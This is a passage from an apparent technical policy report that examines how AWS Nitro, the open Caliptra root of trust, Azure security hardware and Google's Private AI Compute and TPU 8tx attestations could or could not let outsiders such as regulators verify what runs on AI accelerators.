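In May 2023 Amazon wrote the no-access claim into its contract with customers. AWS (2023) announced the clause together with a favorable review of Nitro's design that it had commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. The clause states that AWS personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro instances and no technical means of reading, copying or changing it. It also states that Amazon always logs its use of the administrative commands. AWS's Service Terms of May 2026 had the same wording.

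If the clause is false, a customer has grounds to claim that Amazon broke the contract, whereas a technical paper can be wrong without legal consequences for its publisher. The clause covers every EC2 customer, so a false statement could be expensive, and Amazon's lawyers presumably questioned its engineers closely before agreeing to it. Wilson counts the contract as one of four layers that enforce the rule, along with hardware, software and logs.

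The contract is the weakest of the four as a way to find out the truth. It penalizes a false claim, but the customer would have to discover the access before complaining about it, and the main records of access are Amazon's logs. In the same Service Terms, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to Amazon's servers.

The clause has other limits:

- It describes how things are ("do not have access") and contains no promise to keep the firmware that way.
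- It protects "Your Content". Names, tags and access rules that a customer attaches to its machines do not count as content.
- It covers EC2 instances. Customers who send prompts to Bedrock, Amazon's service for ready-made models, rent no instance of their own. AWS makes a separate claim of zero operator access for Mantle, the software that runs models there.
- It refers to "AWS personnel". Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Annapurna now belongs to a separate organization that reports to Amazon's chief executive and not to the head of AWS. A court would probably still count the people who design AWS's hardware, but the clause doesn't settle the question.

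Amazon's terms are also weaker for products in preview, which currently include Trainium3SR. Amazon supplies these "as is" and advises against using them for sensitive data unless it has told the customer otherwise. For Outposts, Amazon's servers in customers' own buildings, the terms exclude any commitment that depends on Amazon guarding the premises. Amazon hopes to have buyers for Trainium chips outside AWS from 2027. They would need a separate commitment because they would not be renting EC2 instances.

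The AWS Customer Agreement is between Amazon and the users of its services, so a regulator that isn't a customer has no claim under it. The regulator could ask Amazon for a similar statement addressed to itself, with penalties if the statement proved false. It would also want the statement to cover something other than whether Amazon's technicians have read a customer's files, since regulators are rarely trying to find that out.

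### What Amazon could tell a regulator

If Nitro works as Amazon claims, Amazon can't look inside an AI company's instances to find out whether the company has trained a very large model on rented Trainium chips. Amazon is a more independent source for a regulator than the company itself, but the better Nitro protects customers, the less Amazon can report about what they are doing.

Amazon knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. Amazon gives Trainium2's top speed as 667 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At that speed, 10,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the chip is almost twice as fast, so the limit rises to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The actual total is always lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.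 Amazon also cannot tell from the rental records whether the customer trained one large model, trained five small ones, or only used the chips to answer users' questions.

Trainium's hardware profiler may provide better evidence. According to *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design* (Amazon, 2026), it records in fine detail how the chip is working without disturbing that work. Training a model and answering questions with it load a chip differently, so these records could help tell the two apart. Amazon offers the profiler to customers who want to tune their software. It does not say whether its own staff can see the records or whether the chip signs them. Without a signature, a customer could edit the records before passing them on.

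Amazon could also ask the customer. Its terms require customers to supply information about their content when Amazon reasonably needs it to check that they are following the agreement, and they allow Amazon to remove content on a government's order. Either step could help a regulator, but the information would still come from the company under investigation.

Nitro gives a regulator even less when the AI developer is Amazon. Amazon is both the operator and the customer for its own model, Ergo, and any customer can let its staff into its instances. The rule against operator access doesn't limit what Amazon trains there or what data it uses. Amazon would also have launch records and command logs for these instances, but they would record its own conduct.

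## Open-source root-of-trust designs and Microsoft's Azure hardware

A regulator can learn from the documents about Titan and Nitro how Google and Amazon intend their security chips to work. An open-source design is better evidence in one respect, because outsiders can read the code that engineers turn into the chip and look for mistakes or hidden exceptions. Google already builds one such design, Caliptra, into some of its chips. Microsoft helped start Caliptra and has published code for other security hardware in Azure, its cloud. It is difficult, however, to establish that a chip in a data center matches the published code.

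### What Caliptra measures and signs

Caliptra is a small block of circuits, with its own processor and boot ROM, that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip such as a CPU or an accelerator. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia released it in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data center hardware. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts open-source chip projects, publishes the code. According to CHIPS Alliance's slide deck *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute code or use the design, but a committee of the four founders settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each founder has one vote, a major change needs the agreement of three of them.

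In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, Caliptra's boot ROM and the host chip's boot ROM start together when the power comes on. In the original mode, the host chip measures each piece of its firmware and sends the measurement to Caliptra before running that piece. Caliptra's ROM checks and measures Caliptra's own firmware directly. When a verifier later requests the measurements, Caliptra signs those it has collected. The ROM can hold only eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts. If the host chip needs to report more than eight in that time, it must disable attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

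Caliptra derives an identity key from a random secret in the chip's fuses, and the chip's vendor certifies that key. It makes the keys that sign attestations by mixing in a hash of each stage of its own firmware, much as Titan does. It also mixes in the debug setting, so a chip with an open debug interface gets different keys and certificates.

A chip's vendor and its owner can share control of Caliptra's firmware. Both sign it, and if the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra accepts only firmware with both signatures. A cloud company that buys such a chip from AMD can block an update it doesn't want, but cannot install its own without AMD's signature. This benefit disappears when a cloud company designs a chip for its own use, because it would normally hold both keys.

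Caliptra 1.0 mainly kept records and left the host chip to check its own firmware. Version 2.0, from April 2025, added a mode in which Caliptra itself checks the host chip's firmware and authorizes it to run. It also added a way to recover from damaged firmware, and circuits called Adams Bridge for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. In October 2025, Caliptra gained quantum-resistant key exchange and a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). The complete design has about 1.64 million logic gates, and roughly 62% of them do cryptography or handle keys.

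OpenTitan, another open project, is a design for a complete security chip that can stand alone on a board, as Titan does. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes separate identities for the company that created the chip and the company that owns it. Project Cerberus, which Microsoft contributed to OCP in 2017, is a separate chip that checks the firmware of a server's other components.

### Azure's security hardware and Maia

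Cerberus does much the same job in Azure as Titan does at Google. Microsoft gives every Cerberus chip an identity and certifies it through Microsoft's own certificate authority. The chip checks the firmware on the server's components against a list of authorized versions and sends a measurement to Microsoft's Host Attestation Service, which determines whether the server may join Azure and run customers' work. Outsiders can study the Cerberus design, but Microsoft still certifies the chips and runs the verifier.

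Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, presented the newer hardware around it:

- The Datacenter Secure Control Module carries Hydra, the controller through which Microsoft manages a server and diagnoses its faults. Such controllers have privileged connections to the CPU, which makes them a target for attackers. Microsoft designed Hydra with the chipmaker Nuvoton and put a root of trust inside it.
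- Azure Boost runs Azure's own management, network and storage software on a separate controller, much as Amazon's Nitro Cards do.
- The Azure Integrated HSM (hardware security module) stores keys and uses them inside the chip. Software can ask it for a signature but never receives the key.
- Caliptra goes inside individual chips.

Russinovich (2024) explains in *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation* that cloud companies usually keep hardware security modules (HSMs) in central clusters. A program then has to send a request over the network each time it uses a key, or copy the key into its own less protected memory. The Integrated HSM replaces this arrangement. According to Kelly's slides, Microsoft was deploying the chip in all new Azure servers in 2025.

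The Integrated HSM uses code from Cerberus, though the text of the slides does not mention it. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, a public code repository, describes the firmware as based on Cerberus and one of the chip's processors as its root of trust.

It is unclear how much of this covers Maia. The text of Kelly's slides does not mention the accelerator, and neither does Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*, which describes the same hardware. Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the announcement of Maia 100's successor, opens with the chip's speed, its 216 GB of memory and its lower running costs. Caliptra's specification lists accelerators among its intended chips, so Maia is an obvious candidate. The Integrated HSM should also be in the servers around Maia if Microsoft puts it in every new server. A regulator would still have to ask Microsoft which root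 of trust is inside the accelerator, and who holds the keys to its firmware and debug interfaces.

### From open design to working chip

Even if Microsoft confirmed that Maia contains Caliptra, there would be several steps between the published code and the chip in the server. An outsider could check some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | What an outsider can compare | What the outsider has to trust |
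|---|---|---|
| Source code | The public circuit description, boot ROM, firmware and tests | That the chipmaker used this version without changes |
| Synthesis, in which software turns the circuit description into a network of gates | Rough figures, such as the number of gates | The actual network of gates, and how the chipmaker connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip |
| Layout, in which each gate and wire gets its position | Nothing public | The layout, and analog parts such as the source of random noise |
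| Fabrication | Images of a few chips that a laboratory has opened | All the other chips |
| Fuse settings | A hash of some settings, in the chip's certificates | That the chip reports them correctly, and the settings it leaves out |
| Keys | The chain of certificates up to the vendor | That the vendor certifies only keys inside real chips, and keeps no copies |
| Signed firmware | The attested measurement, against a file built from public code | Any firmware whose source is secret |

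**Source code.** CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use Caliptra without modification, but the open-source license lets them change it. The project polices changes through its trademark. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a product must complete a trademark audit before its manufacturer can claim to use Caliptra. OpenTitan also restricts its name to unmodified designs and approved chips. A trademark puts less pressure on a company that makes a chip only for itself, because it doesn't need to advertise the design to buyers.

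**Synthesis and layout.** Even an honest chipmaker could not publish its whole network of gates, because it contains secret constants, including the key Caliptra uses to unscramble the device secret in the fuses. An auditor with confidential access could use standard design software to test whether the gates implement the public code.

The auditor would also have to examine the circuits around Caliptra, since in the original mode the host chip controls what is reported. Caliptra's specification lists a host chip that "sends manipulated measurements" as a threat but leaves the mitigation entry blank. The newer mode should reduce this risk for the firmware that Caliptra checks itself. The specification also leaves analog circuits, the foundry's own components and physical defenses to the chipmaker, so the auditor cannot tell from the public code whether those parts are sound.

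**Fabrication.** Laboratories with specialist equipment can inspect finished chips. In *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes how it exposed the silicon of OpenTitan chips with chemical etching and high-precision milling. It located the security circuits from the light they emit, and tested whether an attacker could extract keys or disrupt the chips' checks. The institute was looking for weaknesses, but a laboratory that also had the chips' layout could look for unauthorized changes.

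Inspectors could learn a good deal about the layout from a few samples, because a factory uses the same masks, the stencils for the circuits, for every chip in a production run. Hiding a second version would require different masks, which are very expensive. A few samples would show much less about fuse settings, which can differ from chip to chip. If a company had changed the fuses in 1% of its chips, an inspector who tested 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding an altered chip. The inspector would have to test about 300 to have a 95% chance.

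**Fuses and keys.** CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out what happens to each new chip at the factory:

1. The factory's test equipment opens the chip for testing and burns in the passwords that control its later stages.
2. The equipment moves the chip to its manufacturing state. It burns in hashes of the keys that will check firmware, and of the public keys that will control debug access.
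3. The device secret goes into the fuses. Caliptra can generate it, or the vendor can supply it from outside.
4. Caliptra derives its identity key and requests a certificate. The equipment passes the request to the vendor's signing hardware, which checks that it came from a Caliptra block and certifies the key.
5. The equipment moves the chip to its production state, which closes the debug interfaces. The chip cannot return to an earlier state.

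If the vendor supplies the device secret in step 3, it can keep a copy and later sign attestations as if it were the chip. A vendor that controls the signing hardware in step 4 could also certify a key that belongs to no chip. Caliptra gives buyers some protection against a stolen secret. After delivery, the owner can burn its own random data into the chip, and Caliptra mixes these data into its later keys, so someone who has only the factory's secret can't reproduce them. However, a hyperscaler that makes chips for itself is both the vendor and the owner, so this step protects it against theft of the secret but doesn't help a regulator.

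The guide gives more detail about debug access than anything Google has published about TPUs. Whoever holds the right private keys can reopen the debug interfaces of a chip in production. Caliptra first erases its secrets, and its certificates show that the interfaces are open, so a verifier could reject the chip. The certificates also contain a hash covering the vendor's and owner's firmware keys and whether protection against old firmware is on. A regulator that knew the correct values could check these remotely if it trusted the silicon that reports them.

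**Signed firmware** is the easiest step to check after the source code. An outsider can compile the public firmware and compare its hash with the measurement in an attestation, as long as the same source always produces an identical file. Microsoft provides the tools and instructions to build the complete firmware image for the Integrated HSM. But it lists no official releases in the repository, so an outsider will not find Microsoft's version there to compare with their own build. In Caliptra's newer mode, a second small processor runs firmware specific to each chip, and the chipmaker may keep that firmware's source secret.

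### What a shared block saves an auditor

In a Hot Chips (2023) presentation, Caliptra's designers argued that an open block "narrows verification and audit", which is a reply to the complaint that outsiders cannot check a whole chip. They compared Caliptra to a door that records entry into a room, where the décor doesn't matter as long as the entrance and exit are secure. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, so concentrating on Caliptra's 1.64 million gates would help auditors greatly.

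The argument is persuasive for the source code. If several chipmakers use the same block, one careful audit helps them all, and a researcher who finds a flaw in one product has probably found it in the others. Anyone who wanted to plant a backdoor in the code would have to get it past engineers from competing companies. The argument is less persuasive for finished chips, because an auditor has to repeat the later checks for each product and make sure firmware can't be loaded some other way. Caliptra's records also cover only firmware and configuration, so a regulator can't use them to tell whether an accelerator with approved firmware is training a prohibited model.

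Firmware changes much more often than silicon, so an audit of it soon goes out of date. OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) is meant to deal with this. Microsoft, which used to review firmware internally, set up the scheme with Google and OCP in 2023 so that approved outside firms could do the reviews. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains how a review works at NCC Group, the security firm that also reviewed Nitro's design.

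The device's maker supplies technical documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts. The reviewers first write or check a threat model, an account of who might attack the device and how. They can then test at three levels: weaknesses in a single component, weaknesses in how components interact, and resistance to physical attack. The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewers test again. In one recent review of resistance to physical attack, reviewers disturbed a device's main chip to try to bypass its firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

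The review produces a short report, signed by the reviewer, that scores each finding but does not pass or fail the device. *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page by IOActive, another reviewer, explains that the report identifies the firmware by its hash. This could solve part of the problem with reference values that come from the code's own author, because the report would show that an outside firm had examined the code with that hash and what problems, if any, it found.

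The maker decides whether anyone else sees the report. If a firmware version has no published report, an outsider can't tell whether nobody reviewed it, the maker is still fixing it, or the findings were embarrassing. A regulator could remove this uncertainty by requiring makers to submit every report. It would also have to require a follow-up review for each new version.

Caliptra has been through this process. NCC Group examined its boot ROM and both stages of its firmware for Microsoft in 2023, and CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides also list the circuit description as audited. A company that builds Caliptra into an accelerator would still need a separate review of the firmware it adds.

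## Attestations an outsider can check

An attestation is evidence about one machine at one moment, whereas a review covers a design or a version of firmware. Someone outside the company can check an attestation without entering the data center, but how much of the checking they can do varies a great deal. Amazon publishes the format of its attestations and leaves customers to compare the measurements. When Google launched its private AI service for phones, most of the comparison took place inside the company.

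### Amazon's attestation documents

Amazon documents Nitro Enclaves most fully. An enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer creates from some of the processor cores and memory of its own instance, the "parent". The customer's administrators can't log in to the enclave, so it suits work on data they should not see.

Suppose a hospital lets a research company analyze its patient records, provided that only one agreed program ever reads them. The company runs that program in an enclave. The hospital holds the key to the encrypted records and has to decide whether to release it:

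1. The hospital sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys and asks the Nitro Hypervisor for an attestation document. It hands over the random number and its new public key.
3. The hypervisor adds its record of what is in the enclave, signs the document and attaches certificates.
4. The enclave passes the document to the hospital.
5. The hospital checks the certificates and the signature.
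6. It compares the random number and the measurements with the ones it expects.
7. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the records' key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave has the private key that can open it.

AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives the contents of the document:

| Field | Content | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| `module_id` | The hypervisor module that issued the document | Tracing where it came from |
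| `timestamp` | Time of issue, in milliseconds | Rejecting old documents |
| `digest` | The hash function, SHA-384 | Recomputing the measurements |
| `pcrs` | The measurements, in numbered registers | Comparing them with the expected values |
| `certificate` | A certificate for the key that signed the document | Checking the signature |
| `cabundle` | The certificates between that one and Amazon's root | Checking that the key is Amazon's |
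| `public_key` | A key that the enclave supplies | Encrypting a reply |
| `user_data` | Up to 1,024 bytes that the enclave supplies | Whatever the two sides have agreed, such as the hash of a file |
| `nonce` | The verifier's random number | Proving that the document is new |

The last three fields are optional, but the hospital should always send a nonce. Without one, the verifier has only the timestamp to show that the document is recent.

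In step 5, the hospital starts from Amazon's root certificate, which it downloaded earlier and compared with the fingerprint AWS publishes. The root key signed the next certificate, the key in that certificate signed the one after it, and so on down to the key that signed the document. The final signature uses a 384-bit elliptic curve algorithm, according to the AWS blog.

The hospital also checks that each certificate is within its validity dates. It can't check whether Amazon has withdrawn a certificate early, because AWS tells verifiers to switch off revocation list checks, the usual way to find out. If someone stole one of the lower keys, forged documents would pass until that key's certificate expired. The root certificate lasts 30 years, so its private key needs the most protection.

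Any competent programmer can write software that runs these checks without Amazon's involvement. But all the certificates are Amazon's, and the format allows only one signature. A successful check therefore shows that a key certified by Amazon signed the document, but no second company confirms the contents.

AWS says an enclave has six measurements. ATA Network's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, an outside guide for developers, lists them. Three identify the software: the whole enclave image, the Linux kernel with its start-up code, and the application. The tools that build the image also calculate these three values, so whoever builds it knows them before the enclave runs.

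If the research company is willing to show its code, the hospital can build the image from source and record the measurement, as with open firmware. This gives the hospital a reference value that neither Amazon nor the research company chose, so it doesn't have to rely on one from the company under examination.

These three values identify the software but not who is running it, because any AWS customer with a copy of the image would get the same values. To tie the document to the research company, the hospital would use two other registers, which hold hashes of the parent's ID and of the role (the named set of permissions) attached to it. The company would have to tell the hospital the ID or the role's name so that the hospital could compute the hash and compare it with the one in the document. The last register identifies the certificate that signed the image.

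None of the six measurements covers the Nitro Hypervisor, which fills in the registers and signs the document. AWS calls the hypervisor the root of trust for attestation. If Amazon installed a hypervisor that reported false measurements, the hospital's checks would still succeed. The document also would not reveal a live update of the hypervisor.

The hospital could also let Amazon's key management service do the checking. It would write the expected measurements into a policy, and the service would release the key only to an enclave whose measurements matched. This saves a lot of programming, but Amazon would then both sign the document and decide whether to accept it. A regulator would do better to build its own verifier, as AWS requires of anyone who uses an outside key service.

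### Ordinary instances and NitroTPM

An enclave gets processor cores and memory from its parent, but no accelerator, so it is unsuited to training or running a large model. Instance attestation, which Amazon introduced in September 2025, covers a whole instance. It uses NitroTPM, a Trusted Platform Module that the Nitro System provides to each instance needing one. The Nitro Hypervisor signs these documents too, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* directs verifiers to the same root certificate.

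The registers have the same numbers as an enclave's but different meanings. This table combines ATA Network's list for enclaves with the one in AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*:

| Register | In an enclave | In an instance with NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The whole enclave image | Amazon's early boot code; the value never changes |
| 1 | Linux kernel and start-up code | Data for the early boot code; the value never changes |
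| 2 | Application | Pluggable code |
| 3 | Role attached to the parent | Data for pluggable firmware |
| 4 | ID of the parent | Boot programs |
| 7 | Not used | Secure Boot policy |
| 8 | Certificate that signed the image | Available to the operating system |
| 12 | Not used | Command line given to the boot program |

To make the result meaningful, the customer starts the instance from an "Attestable AMI". An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, is the disk image from which an instance boots. In an attestable one, the boot program contains hashes of the code that may load after it and blocks any other code. The hash of the boot program, in register 4, therefore covers all the code that the instance will load. The verifier also needs register 12, because a different command line could make an approved operating system start in an unapproved way.

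A customer can instead have the verifier check register 7. This register identifies the Secure Boot policy, including the certificate with which the boot program must be signed. Its value stays the same when the customer installs a new version signed with the same certificate, so the customer doesn't have to update the verifier each time. But old versions signed with that certificate also pass, so a customer who wants to exclude them has to create a new certificate.

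The choice matters more to a regulator than to most customers. Suppose a regulator has approved version 5 of a company's training software. If the regulator checks registers 4 and 12, version 6 fails until the regulator has looked at it. If the regulator checks register 7 instead, the company can sign version 6 itself and the instance passes, whatever the new version does.

Neither method covers the code that Amazon controls. Registers 0 and 1 are meant to record measurements of the first code that runs on the instance, but Amazon keeps both at constant values so that it can update this code without breaking customers' checks. This is convenient for customers, most of whom couldn't act on a changed value anyway, but it also means that an outsider can't detect a change to Amazon's early boot code, even afterward.

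**Trainium.** Instance attestation works on instances with AI chips, most likely including those with Trainium, though a customer should confirm this for the exact instance type. Even there, the attestation documents describe only what the main processors load. None of the registers AWS lists is for an accelerator's identity or firmware. Register 2 covers "pluggable" code, which in the TPM standard means code that a plug-in device supplies for the main processor to run during start-up. It does not include the firmware the device runs internally.

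### Private AI Compute: from the phone to the TPU

Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025, covers the accelerator more explicitly than Amazon's system but lets outsiders check less. It runs Gemini models for phone features that need more computing power than a phone has. The data may include the contents of a user's screen or messages that were end-to-end encrypted, and Google intends that nobody but the user, including Google, can see them. A request travels as follows:

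1. The phone identifies itself to a separate server, which gives it an anonymous token. The phone uses the token later to show that it may use the service, without showing whose phone it is.
2. The phone sends its traffic through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google.
3. The phone checks the identity of a frontend server and opens an encrypted connection to it. This server runs in a virtual machine on an AMD processor.
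4. The frontend server passes the request to an inference pipeline, also in AMD-protected virtual machines. The two sides check each other's credentials first.
5. The pipeline passes the request to a model server on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", again after checks in both directions. Gemini produces the answer there.
6. The answer returns to the phone. The servers discard the user's data at the end of the session.

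The AMD machines in steps 3 and 4 use SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for trusted execution environments. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor and the host's operating system cannot read it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google operates the hypervisor, but AMD makes the chip that protects the memory from it.

In step 5, the user's data leave the part of the system that AMD protects and enter the TPU platform, just before the model reads them. Google describes this platform's properties as "comparable to a typical TEE", which implies that it isn't quite one. The platform relies on Titan and on locked-down software that runs only attested programs and lets nobody open a shell to type commands. Google also mentions memory encryption as a defense against physical theft of data, but doesn't say whether this includes the TPU's own memory.

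### Where Google decides whom to trust

The phone checks only the frontend server. It relies on that server to check the pipeline, and on the pipeline to check the TPU platform. Google calls this "transitive trust". The phone never receives evidence from the TPU platform, so the chain's security depends on the two internal Google systems that decide which servers may join it.

Borg Prime, the central controller of Google's Borg system, assigns programs to machines. Google sends Private AI Compute's programs only to machines with the intended software, and a related control, Binary Authorization for Borg, allows Google's machines to run only signed and authorized code. If Borg Prime put one of Private AI Compute's programs on an unsuitable machine, the phone could not directly detect this.

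Keystore, Google's internal key store, holds the secret keys that the servers use to identify each other. When a server requests one, its Titan chip uses a key installed at the factory to sign a report of the software the server has loaded, from the first rewritable code up to the operating system. If the report matches Google's internal reference values, Google gives the server a secret key. Phones connect only to servers that can prove they hold such a key.

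This resembles the sealed credentials that Google uses on its ordinary machines, and it has the same limitation for outsiders. Google calls the attestation of its servers "internal-facing". Suppose Google approved a new version of the server software that kept copies of users' requests, and added its measurement to the reference values. Titan would report the new software correctly, Google's systems would accept it, and the server would get its key. The phone would connect as before, and no component would have malfunctioned, because Google would have changed only the list of software it accepts.

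It is unclear how much the phone checks for itself in step 3. Google writes that the phone and the frontend server attest to each other. An AMD processor can use a key that AMD certifies to sign a report of what is in its virtual machine. But Google also writes that the phone's assurance rests on the secret key that Google issues, and it doesn't explain how the two checks fit together. If the phone does examine AMD's report, it has some evidence from a second company about the first server in the chain.

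### What the ledger adds

Google also publishes a ledger of the software that Private AI Compute uses. Before a new version of a server program handles any traffic, Google adds the program file's cryptographic hash, or digest, to the ledger. The ledger is meant to be a transparency log, which makes unannounced changes detectable.

The ledger makes some kinds of cheating riskier. In the example above, if Google published the digest of the version that copies requests, an auditor could ask to see the matching program. If Google left the digest out, anyone who later obtained a genuine measurement from the server would have proof that Google had run unlisted software. An employee who knew about the change could also point to the missing entry.

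To find out what a listed program does, an auditor needs the program itself and preferably its source code. Google lets third-party auditors examine both. The auditor can then confirm that the digest of the program it studied matches the one in the ledger. NCC Group has reviewed the system's design.

At launch, outsiders could not confirm that the servers ran the program in the ledger, because they had the ledger but not the servers' signed measurements to compare with it. Phone users could see in a network log when their phone had contacted Private AI Compute, but not what software had handled the request. The ledger also covers only application programs. Google doesn't mention digests for TPU firmware or the Gemini models, so a regulator could not use the ledger to find out which model was running.

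In the same paper, Google announced further steps but set no dates for them. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both phone and server and confirm that it includes only programs Google has endorsed for the service. It also planned more outside audits, wider access to code and program files, and rewards for researchers who find flaws in the system.

Being able to inspect the evidence would help outsiders most, because it would connect the ledger to the running servers. A regulator can test whether Google has properly delivered this. An expert should be able to take the evidence from a real phone session, find every measured program in the ledger and obtain each program for study. Complete evidence would have to cover the TPU platform as well as the AMD server that the phone contacts. Google would still decide which programs to endorse, but outsiders could see and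 examine every program it endorsed.

Google already offers something close to this for another part of the service. When it collects statistics on how people use Private AI Compute, open-source software on AMD-protected machines processes the individual records, and Google says outsiders can verify the software's privacy properties. This software runs on ordinary processors and does a much simpler job than Gemini. A large customer can also ask for more than Google offers by default, as Apple did when it set transparency goals for a platform it built with Google Cloud.

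### TPU 8tx

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced Google's TPU 8tx on November 9, 2026. The system brings AMD's protection closer to the accelerator by combining TPU 8t silicon with fifth-generation AMD EPYC host processors. AMD and Google present it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. It is mainly for running models on sensitive data, but customers can also use it for fine-tuning and other small-scale training.

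An ordinary trusted execution environment on a CPU ends at the edge of the processor. An accelerator outside it is just another device that might be hostile, so the virtual machine keeps it out of its protected memory. Data for the accelerator have to go through an unprotected area, and software has to encrypt them first, which takes time. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD describes a more direct arrangement for TPU 8tx:

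1. The AMD processor runs the customer's software in a virtual machine with encrypted memory.
2. The processor checks the identity and security configuration of each TPU.
3. A TPU that passes gets direct access to the protected memory.
4. Prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU.
5. The TPU works on the data under hardware isolation.

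The check in step 2 improves on Private AI Compute as Google described it in 2025, where the AMD-protected stages and the TPU platform were separate links in the chain. For the check to work, each TPU must be able to prove its identity and report its settings. Google had listed hardware for this in Ironwood, the previous TPU generation.

TPU 8t probably contains such hardware too. According to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026), Vahdat said the new systems are reconfigured versions of existing silicon, not new designs. If so, every TPU 8t should have the necessary circuits, including those with Axion hosts, unless Google adds a separate security chip to the 8tx board.

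AMD claims encryption for the host's memory and data in transit, but only "isolation" for data in the TPU. *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대* (박, 2026), a Korean-language report, likewise describes encryption for data in the CPU's memory and data traveling to the TPU, and hardware-level protection during the computation. Press summaries that mention encryption "at the chip level" don't establish whether the TPU's 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory is encrypted.

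It is equally unclear whether "in transit" includes traffic between TPUs or only the connection between host and TPU. A large model runs across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. TPU 8tx links its chips using Boardfly, the network layout Google developed for TPU 8i. Whether "in transit" covers this traffic would matter to a customer worried about someone with access to the cables.

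AMD certifies a key inside each EPYC host processor, and the processor uses that key to sign a report on the protected virtual machine. An outsider can therefore check the report against AMD's certificates without relying on Google's. Servers with Axion hosts offer no comparable check. TechRadar reports that Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth.

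Neither company has said publicly who signs the TPU's attestations. Google is the obvious candidate, since it designs the chip and certifies the Titan keys in its servers. If Google does sign them, a customer would get AMD's signature for the host and Google's for the accelerator. AMD's processor could confirm that the TPU had presented a key certified by Google, but not that the key was inside a genuine TPU or that the TPU's firmware was trustworthy.

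It is also unclear who would set the reference values for the TPU. If the check uses a list built into Google's software, the customer has to accept Google's judgment. If the customer's own virtual machine receives the TPU's signed measurements, the customer can pass them to an outside verifier and reject firmware that has not been independently reviewed. Google could settle this by publishing the format of the evidence, as Amazon has done for Nitro.

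A smaller question is whether the host processor is a standard product. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, describes the AMD hosts as "custom", which may refer only to the server around a standard EPYC processor. If AMD changed the processor or its firmware for Google, earlier reviews of the standard product would not fully apply.

AMD and Google give different impressions of whether TPU 8tx is available yet. Gibson (2026), in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, reports AMD's statement that its processors are "now powering" the TPU 8tx hosts. Google Cloud still marked the system "coming soon" in mid-November 2026, and Slashdot's summary gives 2027 as its arrival date. TechRadar adds that, according to Google's documentation, customers cannot currently attach any TPUs to Google's confidential virtual machines.

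These statements can all be true if Google has machines running but has not opened them to customers. The safest reading is that TPU 8tx exists but customers could not yet rent it in mid-November. Until they can, outsiders can only read descriptions of its attestation, not check it themselves.

Google also plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centers. The customer would control the building, so a signed statement from the chips would have to provide some of the assurance that Google's guards and cameras provide now.

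The table compares the systems. The entries for Private AI Compute describe it at its launch.

| System | Who signs | Who verifies | Who sets the reference values | Is the accelerator covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro enclave | Amazon | Anyone with Amazon's root certificate, or Amazon's key service | The customer, or an outsider who builds the image from source | No; an enclave has no accelerator |
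| EC2 instance with NitroTPM | Amazon | Anyone with Amazon's root certificate, or Amazon's key service | The customer, but not for Amazon's early boot code | Software on the main processors only; no register for Trainium's firmware |
| Private AI Compute, AMD servers | AMD's processor for the virtual machine; Google's Titan for the machine | Google; the phone checks the first server | Google | These servers only prepare and route requests |
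| Private AI Compute, TPU platform | Google's Titan | Google | Google | The platform is; Google gives no details for the TPU's own firmware |
| TPU 8tx | AMD for the host; unpublished for the TPU, probably Google | The AMD processor checks the TPU; no published procedure for outsiders | Unpublished | Yes, its identity and security configuration, according to AMD |

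## Commissioned security reviews and machine-checked proofs

An outsider who checks an attestation learns which software a machine loaded, but not whether that software does what its maker claims. Google and Amazon have each hired the security firm NCC Group to examine their claims. Amazon has also written a mathematical proof about one component of its newest servers, in a form that a computer can check line by line.

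### The review of Private AI Compute

Google hired NCC Group in the spring of 2025, some months before it launched Private AI Compute. Ten consultants did the work, all of it remotely. NCC Group accounts for their 100 person-days as follows:

| Stage | Person-days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | 21 | The architecture of the whole service |
| June to September, first part | 20 | The encryption and attestation that connect the phone, the frontend server and Google's internal servers |
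| June to September, second part | 44 | The frontend's source code, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the ledger of software, and the limits on outgoing connections |
| Public report | 15 | Writing and reviewing a summary for publication |

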